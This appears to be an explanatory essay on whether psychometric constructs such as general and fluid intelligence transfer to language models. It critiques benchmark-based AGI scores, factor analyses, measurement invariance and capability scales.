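
General knowledge corresponds closely to Gc, and on-the-spot reasoning to Gf. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the list leaves out the physical and sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, that McGrew's version of CHC includes.

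Four of the ten points for on-the-spot reasoning are for matrices. Hendrycks and colleagues use two private sets of matrices, each in words and in pictures. In each format, a model gets no points for a score below the human median, one point for a score from the median up to the 90th percentile, and two for a score at or above the 90th percentile. GPT-5 got two of the four points, so it either scored between the median and the 90th percentile in both formats, or reached the 90th percentile in one and fell below the median in the other.

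GPT-4 earned none. Yet Webb and colleagues had found that its predecessor, GPT-3, did better than the average student on matrices made of digits. Similar models can therefore do well on one matrix test and badly on another, even though both tests supposedly measure the same fluid ability. This suggests that how the problem is written out matters a great deal.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that fluid reasoning, which predicts people's performance on other tests, may not do so for AI, so they give it no more weight than the other nine abilities. They use "fluid" as a label for certain tasks and don't claim that the ability has the same role in a machine.

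This caution makes the score easier to defend, but it also means that the CHC model supports the score less than it may seem to. CHC summarises how test scores vary together across people, while Hendrycks and colleagues use it as a checklist, without examining how scores vary together across models. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related point that CHC theory has independent origins, but how the tests are adapted, how they are weighted and what counts as a pass are choices made for AI.

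Adding up the points is one such choice. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, and it compares averages that penalise an uneven profile to different degrees. If we multiply GPT-5's ten scores and take the tenth root, the result is zero because its memory storage score is zero. A milder formula, which averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result, gives 49%.

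There are practical reasons to penalise a missing ability, but human intelligence testing provides little support for doing so. An overall IQ normally combines subtest scores so that strengths can offset weaknesses. Hebb's patient R.M. had a severe deficit that his Stanford–Binet result didn't reveal. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a total score can mislead and recommend reporting the whole profile, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia.

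### What later models have changed

The website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, but newer models have probably closed the gap in on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5.6 scored 136 on Tracking AI's unpublished matrix test and did equally well with images. A similar result on the private matrices would earn all four points. GPT-5 also missed a point for adaptation, which Hendrycks and colleagues test with Wisconsin card sorting and relate to ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup.

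These three extra points would give GPT-5 full marks for on-the-spot reasoning but raise its total only from 57% to 60%. Puzzle scores don't measure whether a model can remember last week's conversation, and memory storage alone is worth ten points.

In a *Nature* commentary described in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that current systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. A system with uneven abilities can meet such a standard and still fail one that requires it to match an educated adult in every area.

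### The claim that CHC and language models are incompatible

In November 2025, Reddy argued in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* that applying CHC to language models is a category error, like measuring the athleticism of a river. Reddy gave models questions from four CHC areas and scored each answer in two ways. Exact-match scoring accepted only the expected text. For the other score, a language model judged whether the answer contained the right idea.

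| Area | Judge's score | Exact-match score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 59% | 42% | 0.69 |
| Crystallised intelligence | 37% | 100% | Undefined |
| Quantitative reasoning | 71% | 26% | 0.36 |
| Reading and writing | 50% | 10% | 0.33 |

In the row for crystallised intelligence, the judge rejected most of the answers that matched the expected text, even though a matching answer must contain the right idea. A scoring error would explain this contradiction much more simply than Reddy's claim that it proves human categories don't apply to machines.

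Reddy's own example suggests such an error. A model answers that the capital of France is Paris and adds some history, and exact-match scoring gives it zero because the expected answer is just "Paris". But according to the results, no answer in this area scored zero. In the abstract, exact-match accuracy on crystallised tasks approaches zero in one sentence and is 100% in the next.

The main statistic, a correlation of 0.175 between the two kinds of score, depends heavily on this row. It can be reproduced from the averages, standard deviations and correlations for the four areas. Leaving out the crystallised questions raises the correlation to about 0.47.

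The IQ scores are no more reliable. One method in the paper gives Gemini 2.5 Flash an IQ of 121.4 and GPT-5 an IQ of 100, although the judge rated GPT-5 higher in all four areas. A second method gives Gemini 2.5 Flash an IQ of 80.7.

Reddy also presents several theorems. According to one, the general factor in language models is a function of training data, architecture, sensitivity to prompts and how models divide up text, and has nothing in common with human *g*. Reddy neither specifies the function nor offers a proof.

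Another paper puts the probability that eight models would all answer 50 questions correctly at 10⁻¹²⁰. This calculation treats every answer as a coin toss. If each model had a 99.9% chance of answering each question correctly, all eight would get perfect scores about two times in three.

Reddy also objects that CHC assumes human limits, such as a small working memory, whereas language models have perfect recall of the text in front of them. But factor analysis requires only that scores differ between test takers. GPT-5's recall is also imperfect in practice, since it did badly on a picture test of working memory even with a full record of its earlier moves.

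Reddy is right that exact-match scoring can penalise a language model for a long answer, so a test written for people may underestimate the model's ability. The data don't support the larger conclusion. The four-ability CHC model failed among 591 language models, which is better evidence that human categories fit machines badly.

### Generality in place of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop using intelligence to evaluate models altogether. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI. Generality means that a system should do well on many tasks. Stability means that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and realism that intelligence is a real property that explains success. They want to keep only generality, which they define as a model's expected score over a distribution of tasks:

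generality = Σ (share of task *t*) × (score on task *t*)

Suppose a model scores 0.9 on programming, 0.8 on summarising and 0.4 on legal questions. For a company whose work is 50% programming, 30% summarising and 20% law, its generality is 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.77. For a company whose work is 20% programming, 20% summarising and 60% law, it is 0.58. The number depends on what the user wants done, and nobody has to decide whether legal questions test fluid or crystallised ability to calculate it.

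To show that generality doesn't depend on the other assumptions, Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains for a fixed set, handball and badminton, and fails at polo. The second looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and fails because no such quantity suits all three sports. The third optimises average performance and succeeds. The story shows that an engineer can aim for generality without believing in intelligence, but because Dhar and colleagues stipulate the outcomes, it can't show that intelligence isn't real.

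They also argue that testing a model on *n* tasks instead of one reduces the error in estimating its generality by a factor of √*n*. This is correct if the tasks are a random sample, but their final formula wrongly implies that asking more questions per task helps just as much. If a model's accuracy varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, a test with four tasks has a standard error of at least 10 points, however many questions each task has.

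Dhar and colleagues then argue that an average isn't enough, because one model may fail only on hard tasks and another on easy ones. They add a measure from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, which is high when a system solves nearly everything up to some difficulty. The addition is sensible but gives them two definitions of generality, which can rank the same models differently.

The proposal is useful for choosing a model for known work, but it doesn't remove the problem of novelty. If developers have trained a model on the tasks in the sample, its average score will overestimate its performance on the rest. An average also can't show which untested tasks a model will do badly on, whereas psychologists use abilities such as Gf partly to make such predictions.

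### The same puzzle for a person and a model

In this invented matrix, every cell contains two symbols:

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|
| circle, cross | cross, star | circle, star |
| square, dot | dot, line | square, line |
| triangle, ring | ring, arrow | ? |

A person who has never met the rule might first try adding the first two cells together, but in the top row that would put a cross in the third cell, which has none. Eventually she notices that every symbol appears in exactly two cells of its row. The third row has two rings but only one triangle and one arrow, so the missing cell contains a triangle and an arrow. In Spearman's and Raven's terms, her reasoning is eductive because she worked out the relation from the cells themselves.

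A model trained on thousands of matrices with this rule could give the same answer and get the same mark, but it would already have the relation that the person had to discover. The hardest step would therefore be reproductive for the model. It would still have to apply the rule to new symbols, so the whole solution would be reproductive only if its training data had included this exact item.

One reply is that people practise too, and nobody concludes that those who have seen a few matrices can't reason. Raven ordered his problems so that the early ones would teach people how to approach the later ones, and practice books for such tests are easy to buy. Gignac and Szodorai quote Carpenter and colleagues' remark that extensive practice would make the matrices easier, because managing the goals would become routine.

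The reply is right that novelty comes in degrees:

| What the test taker has met before | What is left to work out |
|---|---|
| The same item | Nothing |
| The same rule with other symbols | Which rule applies, and the missing cell |
| Each rule separately, but never together | How the rules combine |
| Matrices, but not this rule | The rule itself |
| No matrices at all | What the task is, then the rule |

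Most adults who take a matrix test are probably near the bottom of this table. Barrett and colleagues' network was trained on far more matrices, 1.2 million in all. A person doing one a minute for eight hours a day would need almost seven years to complete that many. Yet the network's performance fell to chance on a combination of rule and feature that it had not been trained on.

A test that requires no knowledge isn't necessarily novel. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) present ProofGrid, a benchmark in which models write, check and repair proofs in abstract logic. They argue that its problems require fluid intelligence because the symbols have no meaning and there are no facts to remember. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had scored 99.5% on a 2025 mathematics competition, consistently ranked in the bottom half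 of 24 models. On one proof-writing task it scored 6%, while the related model o3 scored 22%.

This is good evidence that success in competitions doesn't guarantee skill at abstract proof. It is weaker evidence that ProofGrid measures fluid intelligence, because logic textbooks contain many proofs of a similar kind. A student who has taken a logic course solves such problems with a practised method, which Cattell would have counted as crystallised, and a model could be doing the same.

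### Investment theory for a system with one training process

Cattell's investment theory requires a fluid ability that exists before the learning it makes possible. A language model typically begins training with random parameters, so it can't solve anything at first. Training adjusts the same parameters to make the model better at recalling facts and following arguments. In this sense, all of a model's reasoning is crystallised in origin, even when the model works on new problems.

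One could instead look for fluid ability in the learning process. The architecture and training method affect how much a model learns from a given amount of text, much as Cattell thought fluid ability affects how much a child learns from a year at school. This is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. But fluid ability would then be a property of how developers build a model, and a matrix test of the finished model doesn't measure that.

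Another candidate for Gf is what a trained model can work out during a conversation from information that wasn't in its training data. This is nearer to what psychologists mean by the term, but the investment doesn't last. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. If such a model works out a company's accounting rules on Monday, it has to start again on Tuesday unless someone supplies the notes. Developers can make up for poor memory with very long inputs or a search tool, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". The model can then give an answer that looks like crystallised knowledge without having retained anything.

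Developers can make the learning last through further training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever tended to produce good answers. A solution that once took a long search can become routine, which is the closest parallel to Cattell's investment. His theory would then predict that, of two models with equal knowledge, the one better at unfamiliar problems will gain more knowledge from the same new material.

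The influence could also run the other way, because models acquire much of their reasoning by learning from text. Kievit and colleagues reported a similar effect in young people, whose vocabulary predicted later gains on matrices. Cattell thought that interests also help determine what people learn. Developers largely determine what a model learns, so how much it knows about law may depend more on their choice of training data than on how well it reasons.

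## Evidence that would justify the transfer

Someone who says that language models have general intelligence in the psychologists' sense is making three claims. Each is stronger than the one before and needs its own kind of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Models' scores share a factor | A defined population of distinct models and a broad set of tests |
| That factor has a single cause | Experiments that change one ability and measure the others |
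| The cause is the same attribute as in people | Tests that work the same way in both groups, and scores that predict the same things outside the tests |

In people, psychologists have firmly established only the shared factor. They still dispute whether *g* has a single cause, so nobody can say exactly what a model would need to have the same attribute, but researchers can collect much of the evidence without settling that dispute.

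### A defined population and a broad battery

The ADeLe Team name two preconditions for interpreting a factor analysis, a stable population of test takers and a diverse set of tests. They argue that human populations are stable enough, relying partly on children's test results from France, Spain and the United States. Those results are better evidence of stability between countries than over time. The population of language models, however, changes every few months.

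A strong factor among the models of March 2024 is real for those models even though the population keeps changing, but researchers can't assume that later models will show it. They could specify the factor and its loadings in advance, then test whether the same structure fits models released afterwards. They would also have to allow for differences in size and release date.

Another difficulty is deciding what counts as one test taker. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, ask whether a language model is more like an individual or a population, since instructions can make it answer as many different characters. The most defensible unit for a factor of ability is probably an independently trained model at one stated setting, because leaderboards contain many near-copies. The choice can matter a great deal. In *One Capability or Many?*, removing a few extra configurations of the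 same models changed the strength of the first factor more than adjusting for release date did.

A battery's breadth is also hard to judge, because a benchmark's name is a poor guide to its content. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that the developers of 14 benchmarks said they were measuring with the abilities that the team itself rated the questions as measuring. For nine benchmarks, the two sets of abilities did not overlap.

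A model's average score also depends on the mix of questions. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a widely used benchmark of academic knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model that gets 90% on law and 50% on chemistry averages 84% over these questions, while a model with the opposite strengths averages 56%. Law counts almost six times as much as chemistry in these averages, though nothing about general ability requires that weighting.

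Researchers could check whether Spearman's indifference of the indicator holds for language models by giving the same models two batteries of ten benchmarks each, with different content. If every benchmark loads 0.81 on the general factor, the average in Ilić and Gignac's sample, and the batteries have nothing else in common, the two totals should correlate at 0.95. A much lower correlation would mean that at least one of the batteries is too narrow.

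### Training one ability and measuring the others

A factor that passed these checks could still come from developers' budgets, from overlapping processes or from one underlying ability. Experiments can help separate these explanations, and they are much easier with models than with people because researchers can copy a model exactly. They can train one copy on a single ability and then compare the two copies on the other abilities. The second copy should get the same amount of training on unrelated material, because any extra training might teach a model to answer in the expected format.

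The three tests that illustrated process overlap theory show what to look for. Each pair shares one process (resisting distraction, for the first two), and all three tests load 0.71 on a single factor. Suppose that training on the first test raises a model's score on it by 0.71 standard deviations. The gains on the other two depend on why the tests correlate:

| Why the tests correlate | What the training raises | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
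|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | The common cause, by 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Overlapping processes | Resisting distraction, by 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Separate investment by developers | Only the ability that test 1 measures | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |

A common cause should raise scores on untrained tests in proportion to their loadings. In the four-test example at the start, suppose that arithmetic training raised matrix-puzzle scores (loading 0.60) by 0.30 standard deviations. If *g* was responsible, it must have risen by 0.50 standard deviations. Vocabulary scores (0.80) should then rise by 0.40 and digit-recall scores (0.50) by 0.25.

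One experiment of this kind wouldn't be decisive. If only the trained test improved, a defender of a common cause could say that the training had taught a skill specific to that test, as defenders of *g* can say about failed working memory training. That reply would be less convincing if ten very different training programmes each improved only the test it trained. The programmes also need to be narrow, because training that improved both of the first test's processes would raise the other two tests equally and make overlap look like a common cause.

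Gains in exact proportion to the loadings would count against separate investment and against overlap between a few processes, but not against Thomson's random sampling model, in which tests overlap in thousands of tiny processes. In that model, tests with higher loadings use more of these processes, so improving all the processes that one test uses also raises scores on every other test in proportion to its loading.

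Sühr and colleagues think it absurd to claim that training a model on legal questions would increase its general intelligence. They may well be right, but they assume the result of the experiment that would test this. If legal training also improved chemistry and programming scores in proportion to their loadings on the general factor, that would be strong evidence for a general ability.

The evidence so far comes mostly from comparing models that differ in many ways at once. In Burnell's sample of 29 models, instruction tuning was associated with better reasoning and worse language modelling. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, compared 15 models and found that knowledge depended mainly on size. Models trained to reason step by step before answering did better at logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly,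 questions about what other people believe. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, answered 74.8% of all the questions correctly, compared with 68.3% for a 405-billion-parameter model without that training. This suggests that developers can raise knowledge and reasoning separately, which would be odd if a single cause controlled both. But the two models came from different companies and had different training data, so an experiment on copies of one model would be more convincing.

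### When equal scores mean equal ability

If experiments did reveal a single cause in models, it could still differ from whatever causes *g* in people. One necessary condition for treating them as the same is measurement invariance, which Sühr and colleagues explain with this equation for the score on a test or question:

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The intercept is the expected score at an ability of zero, where zero is an agreed reference point such as the human average. The loading here is how many points the score rises for each unit of ability. It equals the correlation between score and ability when both are measured in standard deviations. A test is invariant if people and models of equal ability have the same distribution of scores.

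Suppose a test has a loading of 1 for both people and models, and an intercept of 0 for people. Ignoring measurement error, a person who scores 2 has an ability of 2. Suppose also that the models saw some of the questions in training, which adds 1.5 points to every model's score, so their intercept is 1.5. A model that scores 2 then has an ability of only (2 − 1.5) / 1 = 0.5, and a person with that ability would score 0.5.

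A factor analysis of the models would not reveal that 1.5 points had been added to every score, because the correlations would be unchanged and the loadings would still match people's. Equal loadings allow researchers to compare differences between models with differences between people, so two models one point apart differ in ability as much as two people one point apart. Comparing a model with a person also requires equal intercepts.

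Unequal loadings can produce the opposite error. If the models' intercept were 0 but each unit of ability added only half a point to their scores, a score of 2 would mean an ability of 4, and the test would underestimate the models' ability.

The clearest results on invariance come from personality questionnaires. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) concludes that either current models do not have human personality or the questionnaires do not measure the same thing in them as in people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that a standard questionnaire failed with three models. They tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, a bias of up to 1.5 points, and their answers did not group into the five traits that psychologists find in people. The usual measure of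 consistency between answers was still sometimes acceptable.

Average scores can hide such a failure. Someone who answers 4 out of 5 to every statement gets 4 on the statements that describe a trait and, after reverse scoring, 2 on those that describe its opposite, for an average of 3. In one human sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, the averages for the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so this person's scores would look normal.

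Agreeing with everything does not help on an ability test, because the questions have right answers, but contamination and familiarity with the format can shift an intercept in a similar way. Sühr and colleagues doubt that benchmarks are invariant even between models, because developers train the models on different data. Comparisons between models on a leaderboard may therefore have the same problem as comparisons between people and machines.

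### Comparing individual questions

The intercept, set at 1.5 in the example, is hard to find in practice because a higher intercept and a higher ability both raise the score. If leaked questions raised every test score in proportion to the test's loading, no analysis of the totals could distinguish the leak from greater ability, so researchers have to look at individual questions.

The standard method is to match test takers from two groups on their total scores, then compare their success on each question. These are invented results for people and models who both average 60% on four matrix puzzles:

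| Puzzle | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| A simple progression | 80% | 82% |
| An unfamiliar rule with new symbols | 55% | 54% |
| A rotation shown as a picture | 70% | 25% |
| A hard puzzle that has been online for years | 35% | 79% |

The first two puzzles seem to work the same way in both groups, so they could anchor a common scale. The rotation puzzle is much harder for the models, perhaps because they process images poorly, and the old puzzle is much easier, perhaps because it was in their training data. If nearly every puzzle showed a similar gap, equal total scores would be very weak evidence of equal ability.

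Biased questions also affect the totals this method uses for matching, so if all the questions had leaked equally, none would stand out. Newly written questions are a better anchor, as long as people find them exactly as hard as the old ones. In the worked example, a person with an ability of 2 would still score 2 on the new questions, but the model's score would fall from 2 to 0.5. The drop of 1.5 is the effect of having seen the old questions.

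The gap between o3's IQ scores on public and unpublished questions would measure this effect only if people found the two tests equally hard. New questions of a familiar type also do not remove the effect of practice with that type.

### Predicting something outside the tests

A test should also predict things other than test scores. Sühr and colleagues imagine developers who support a new benchmark, IntelliBench, by showing that models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on it. The same correlation would appear if all the benchmarks reflected only the amount of computation used in training. Predicting a held-out task from the rest, as Kearns did, is a stricter check, but the held-out task still came from the same collection.

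Sühr and colleagues therefore want a test of machine intelligence to correlate strongly with indicators of the human trait. Some indicators, such as years of schooling, have no obvious machine equivalent, but others do. For example, people with high IQs tend to learn new material quickly, so researchers could give a model the same manual as a group of people and measure how much it improves at unfamiliar work.

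If the attribute is the same, a person and a model with equal test scores should improve by about the same amount. Showing that better models learn more than worse ones would not be enough, because every model could still learn far less than a person with the same score.

Tests that look reasonable can fail this kind of check badly. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, and some correlated negatively with it. Attitude questionnaires are more prone to this failure than ability tests, though, because a model can state a view and act differently, while an ability test requires it to actually solve the puzzle.

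Epoch's index, an ability measure, predicts models' time horizons well, but nobody has used it to check whether a person and a model with the same score can complete equally long tasks.

### Rating what each question demands

Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid the dependence on a population altogether. Their method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026. It starts from the questions instead of the test takers, using written guidelines that define 18 kinds of demand, each with levels from 0 (none) to 5 or above.

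Zhou and colleagues suggest, for example, that a well-known puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. In the puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and goes away, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it.

GPT-4o rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of these questions, its agreement with the consensus of five people averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. A model's ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose other demands are no higher. Llama 3.1 405B's ability in natural science was 4.3. Adding other models to the study would not change this figure, but it could change a factor score or a score on Epoch's index.

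The ratings also help predict which questions a model will answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues took pairs of questions, one that a model got right and one it got wrong, and measured how often the forecast was higher for the one it got right. Guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 for unfamiliar benchmarks. A language model trained to make forecasts from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on unfamiliar ones.

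These forecasts are good evidence that the ratings capture much of what makes a question hard for a model. They don't support the claim that ability is on a ratio scale, where an ability of 4 is twice an ability of 2. The forecasts came from decision trees, which use only the order of the levels, so relabelling levels 0 to 5 as 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 would produce essentially the same forecasts.

The highest ability scores depend on another assumption. The best models still solve many questions at level 5, so the data don't show where their success would fall to half. Zhou and colleagues complete each curve by adding an artificial point with zero success at level 20, and they give that point half of the total weight.

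ADeLe deals with contamination by rating how unusual each question is, since a model is less likely to have seen an unusual question in training. GPT-4o assigned these ratings, and nobody checked them against the models' training data. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and its results were the easiest to predict on familiar tasks, though only slightly easier than those of Llama 3.1 405B.

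Zhou and colleagues tested no people, so they can't say whether the ratings explain human errors as well as they explain model errors. With their ratings, researchers could easily test this by giving people the same questions and checking whether a person and a model with the same levels of the 18 abilities get the same ones right.

### People and models on four shared scales

The four-axis extension of Epoch's index, from August 2026, includes nine human groups among its test takers, from average people to committees of experts. Ho and colleagues gave each model a single capability, but the extension gives every test taker four skills and every benchmark four loadings, which determine how much each skill counts.

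Each skill is named after the benchmarks that depend on it most. The label "fluid intelligence" comes mainly from ARC puzzles and a visual test. The other three skills are scientific knowledge and reasoning, the ability to work through long tasks, and performance on older question-answering benchmarks. In the main results, the best models were ahead of every human group on science. On fluid intelligence, they were ahead of average people but behind experts. The fluid intelligence result is probably out of date now that GPT-6.2 Astra has nearly solved ARC-AGI-2.

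The extension predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did. But only 6% of the table contains scores, and the average test taker has about six. Without further assumptions, repeated runs found different sets of skills. The designers therefore required experts to be at least as good as average people at every skill, and assumed that each new version of a model would probably improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the best models were still below average people on fluid intelligence.

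A larger problem is that the designers assumed measurement invariance instead of testing it. Each benchmark has one difficulty and one set of loadings for both people and models. If leaked questions raised models' scores on a science benchmark, the estimate of their scientific skill would rise too. A version with separate difficulties for people and models could show whether the assumption holds, but it would need far more scores from both groups on the same benchmarks.

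The human groups are also represented by averages, which don't show how abilities vary from one person to another. Cattell identified fluid intelligence from such variation, but the index uses his term for a skill inferred mostly from differences between models.

### Scales without equal units

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, and that IQ doesn't either. On a thermometer, which does have equal units, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Without equal units, scores may show which of two models is better, but not whether one improvement is larger than another.

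*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes the same point with FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 hard mathematics problems. A model that solves half of them is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, but the scores don't show how much better.

Epoch's index seems to provide equal units by converting scores with an S-shaped curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% is one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% is two. Lewis replies that these units come from the choice of curve. With a straight line instead, the second improvement would be only 1.65 times as large as the first. He notes that the two versions fit the data almost equally well, accounting for 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation.

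Lewis accepts that this choice makes little difference overall. He is more concerned about the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same curve, differing only in position and slope. Without it, researchers can recover only the order of the models. If they also assume that every benchmark has the same slope, one step up the scale multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every question, which gives the scale a real unit. But that unit measures success at answering benchmark questions, which may not be proportional to ability at mathematics or programming.

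Time horizons are measured in minutes, which are equal units of time but, as Lewis shows, an odd unit of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to time horizon, the 426-minute gain from one to the other would be more progress than the entire history of computing had made up to Opus 4.5.

In a reply to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, one reader pointed out that temperature is less simple than it looks. Gas thermometers and electrical conductivity thermometers agree only at the points where people calibrate them to agree, and a degree near absolute zero is much harder to remove than a degree at room temperature. Scientists still use temperature successfully because it helps them predict things they care about, and the reader thought that narrower measures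 of AI could be useful in the same way.

Lewis had himself discussed how physicists arrived at a good temperature scale by improving their thermometers and their theory together. He thinks AI researchers might eventually do the same, though he expects it to be harder. Another reader said nearly everyone who works on these metrics agrees with Lewis. A third argued that Epoch's index and time horizons express the same thing in different units, so steady progress on one is exponential progress on the other. Lewis would agree, and it illustrates his point, since the same models can seem to be improving steadily or explosively depending on the unit.

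The objection weakens graphs of AI progress more than it weakens comparisons between people and machines. Rank correlations can reveal a shared factor using only the order of the models. Measurement invariance does not depend on equal units either, because it requires that people and models of equal ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, and stretching the ability scale in the same way for both groups would not change whether they do.

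Training experiments are more vulnerable because the prediction that gains will be proportional to loadings depends on how large the gains are. Researchers can avoid most of the difficulty by looking for cases where one explanation predicts a gain on an untrained test and another predicts none.
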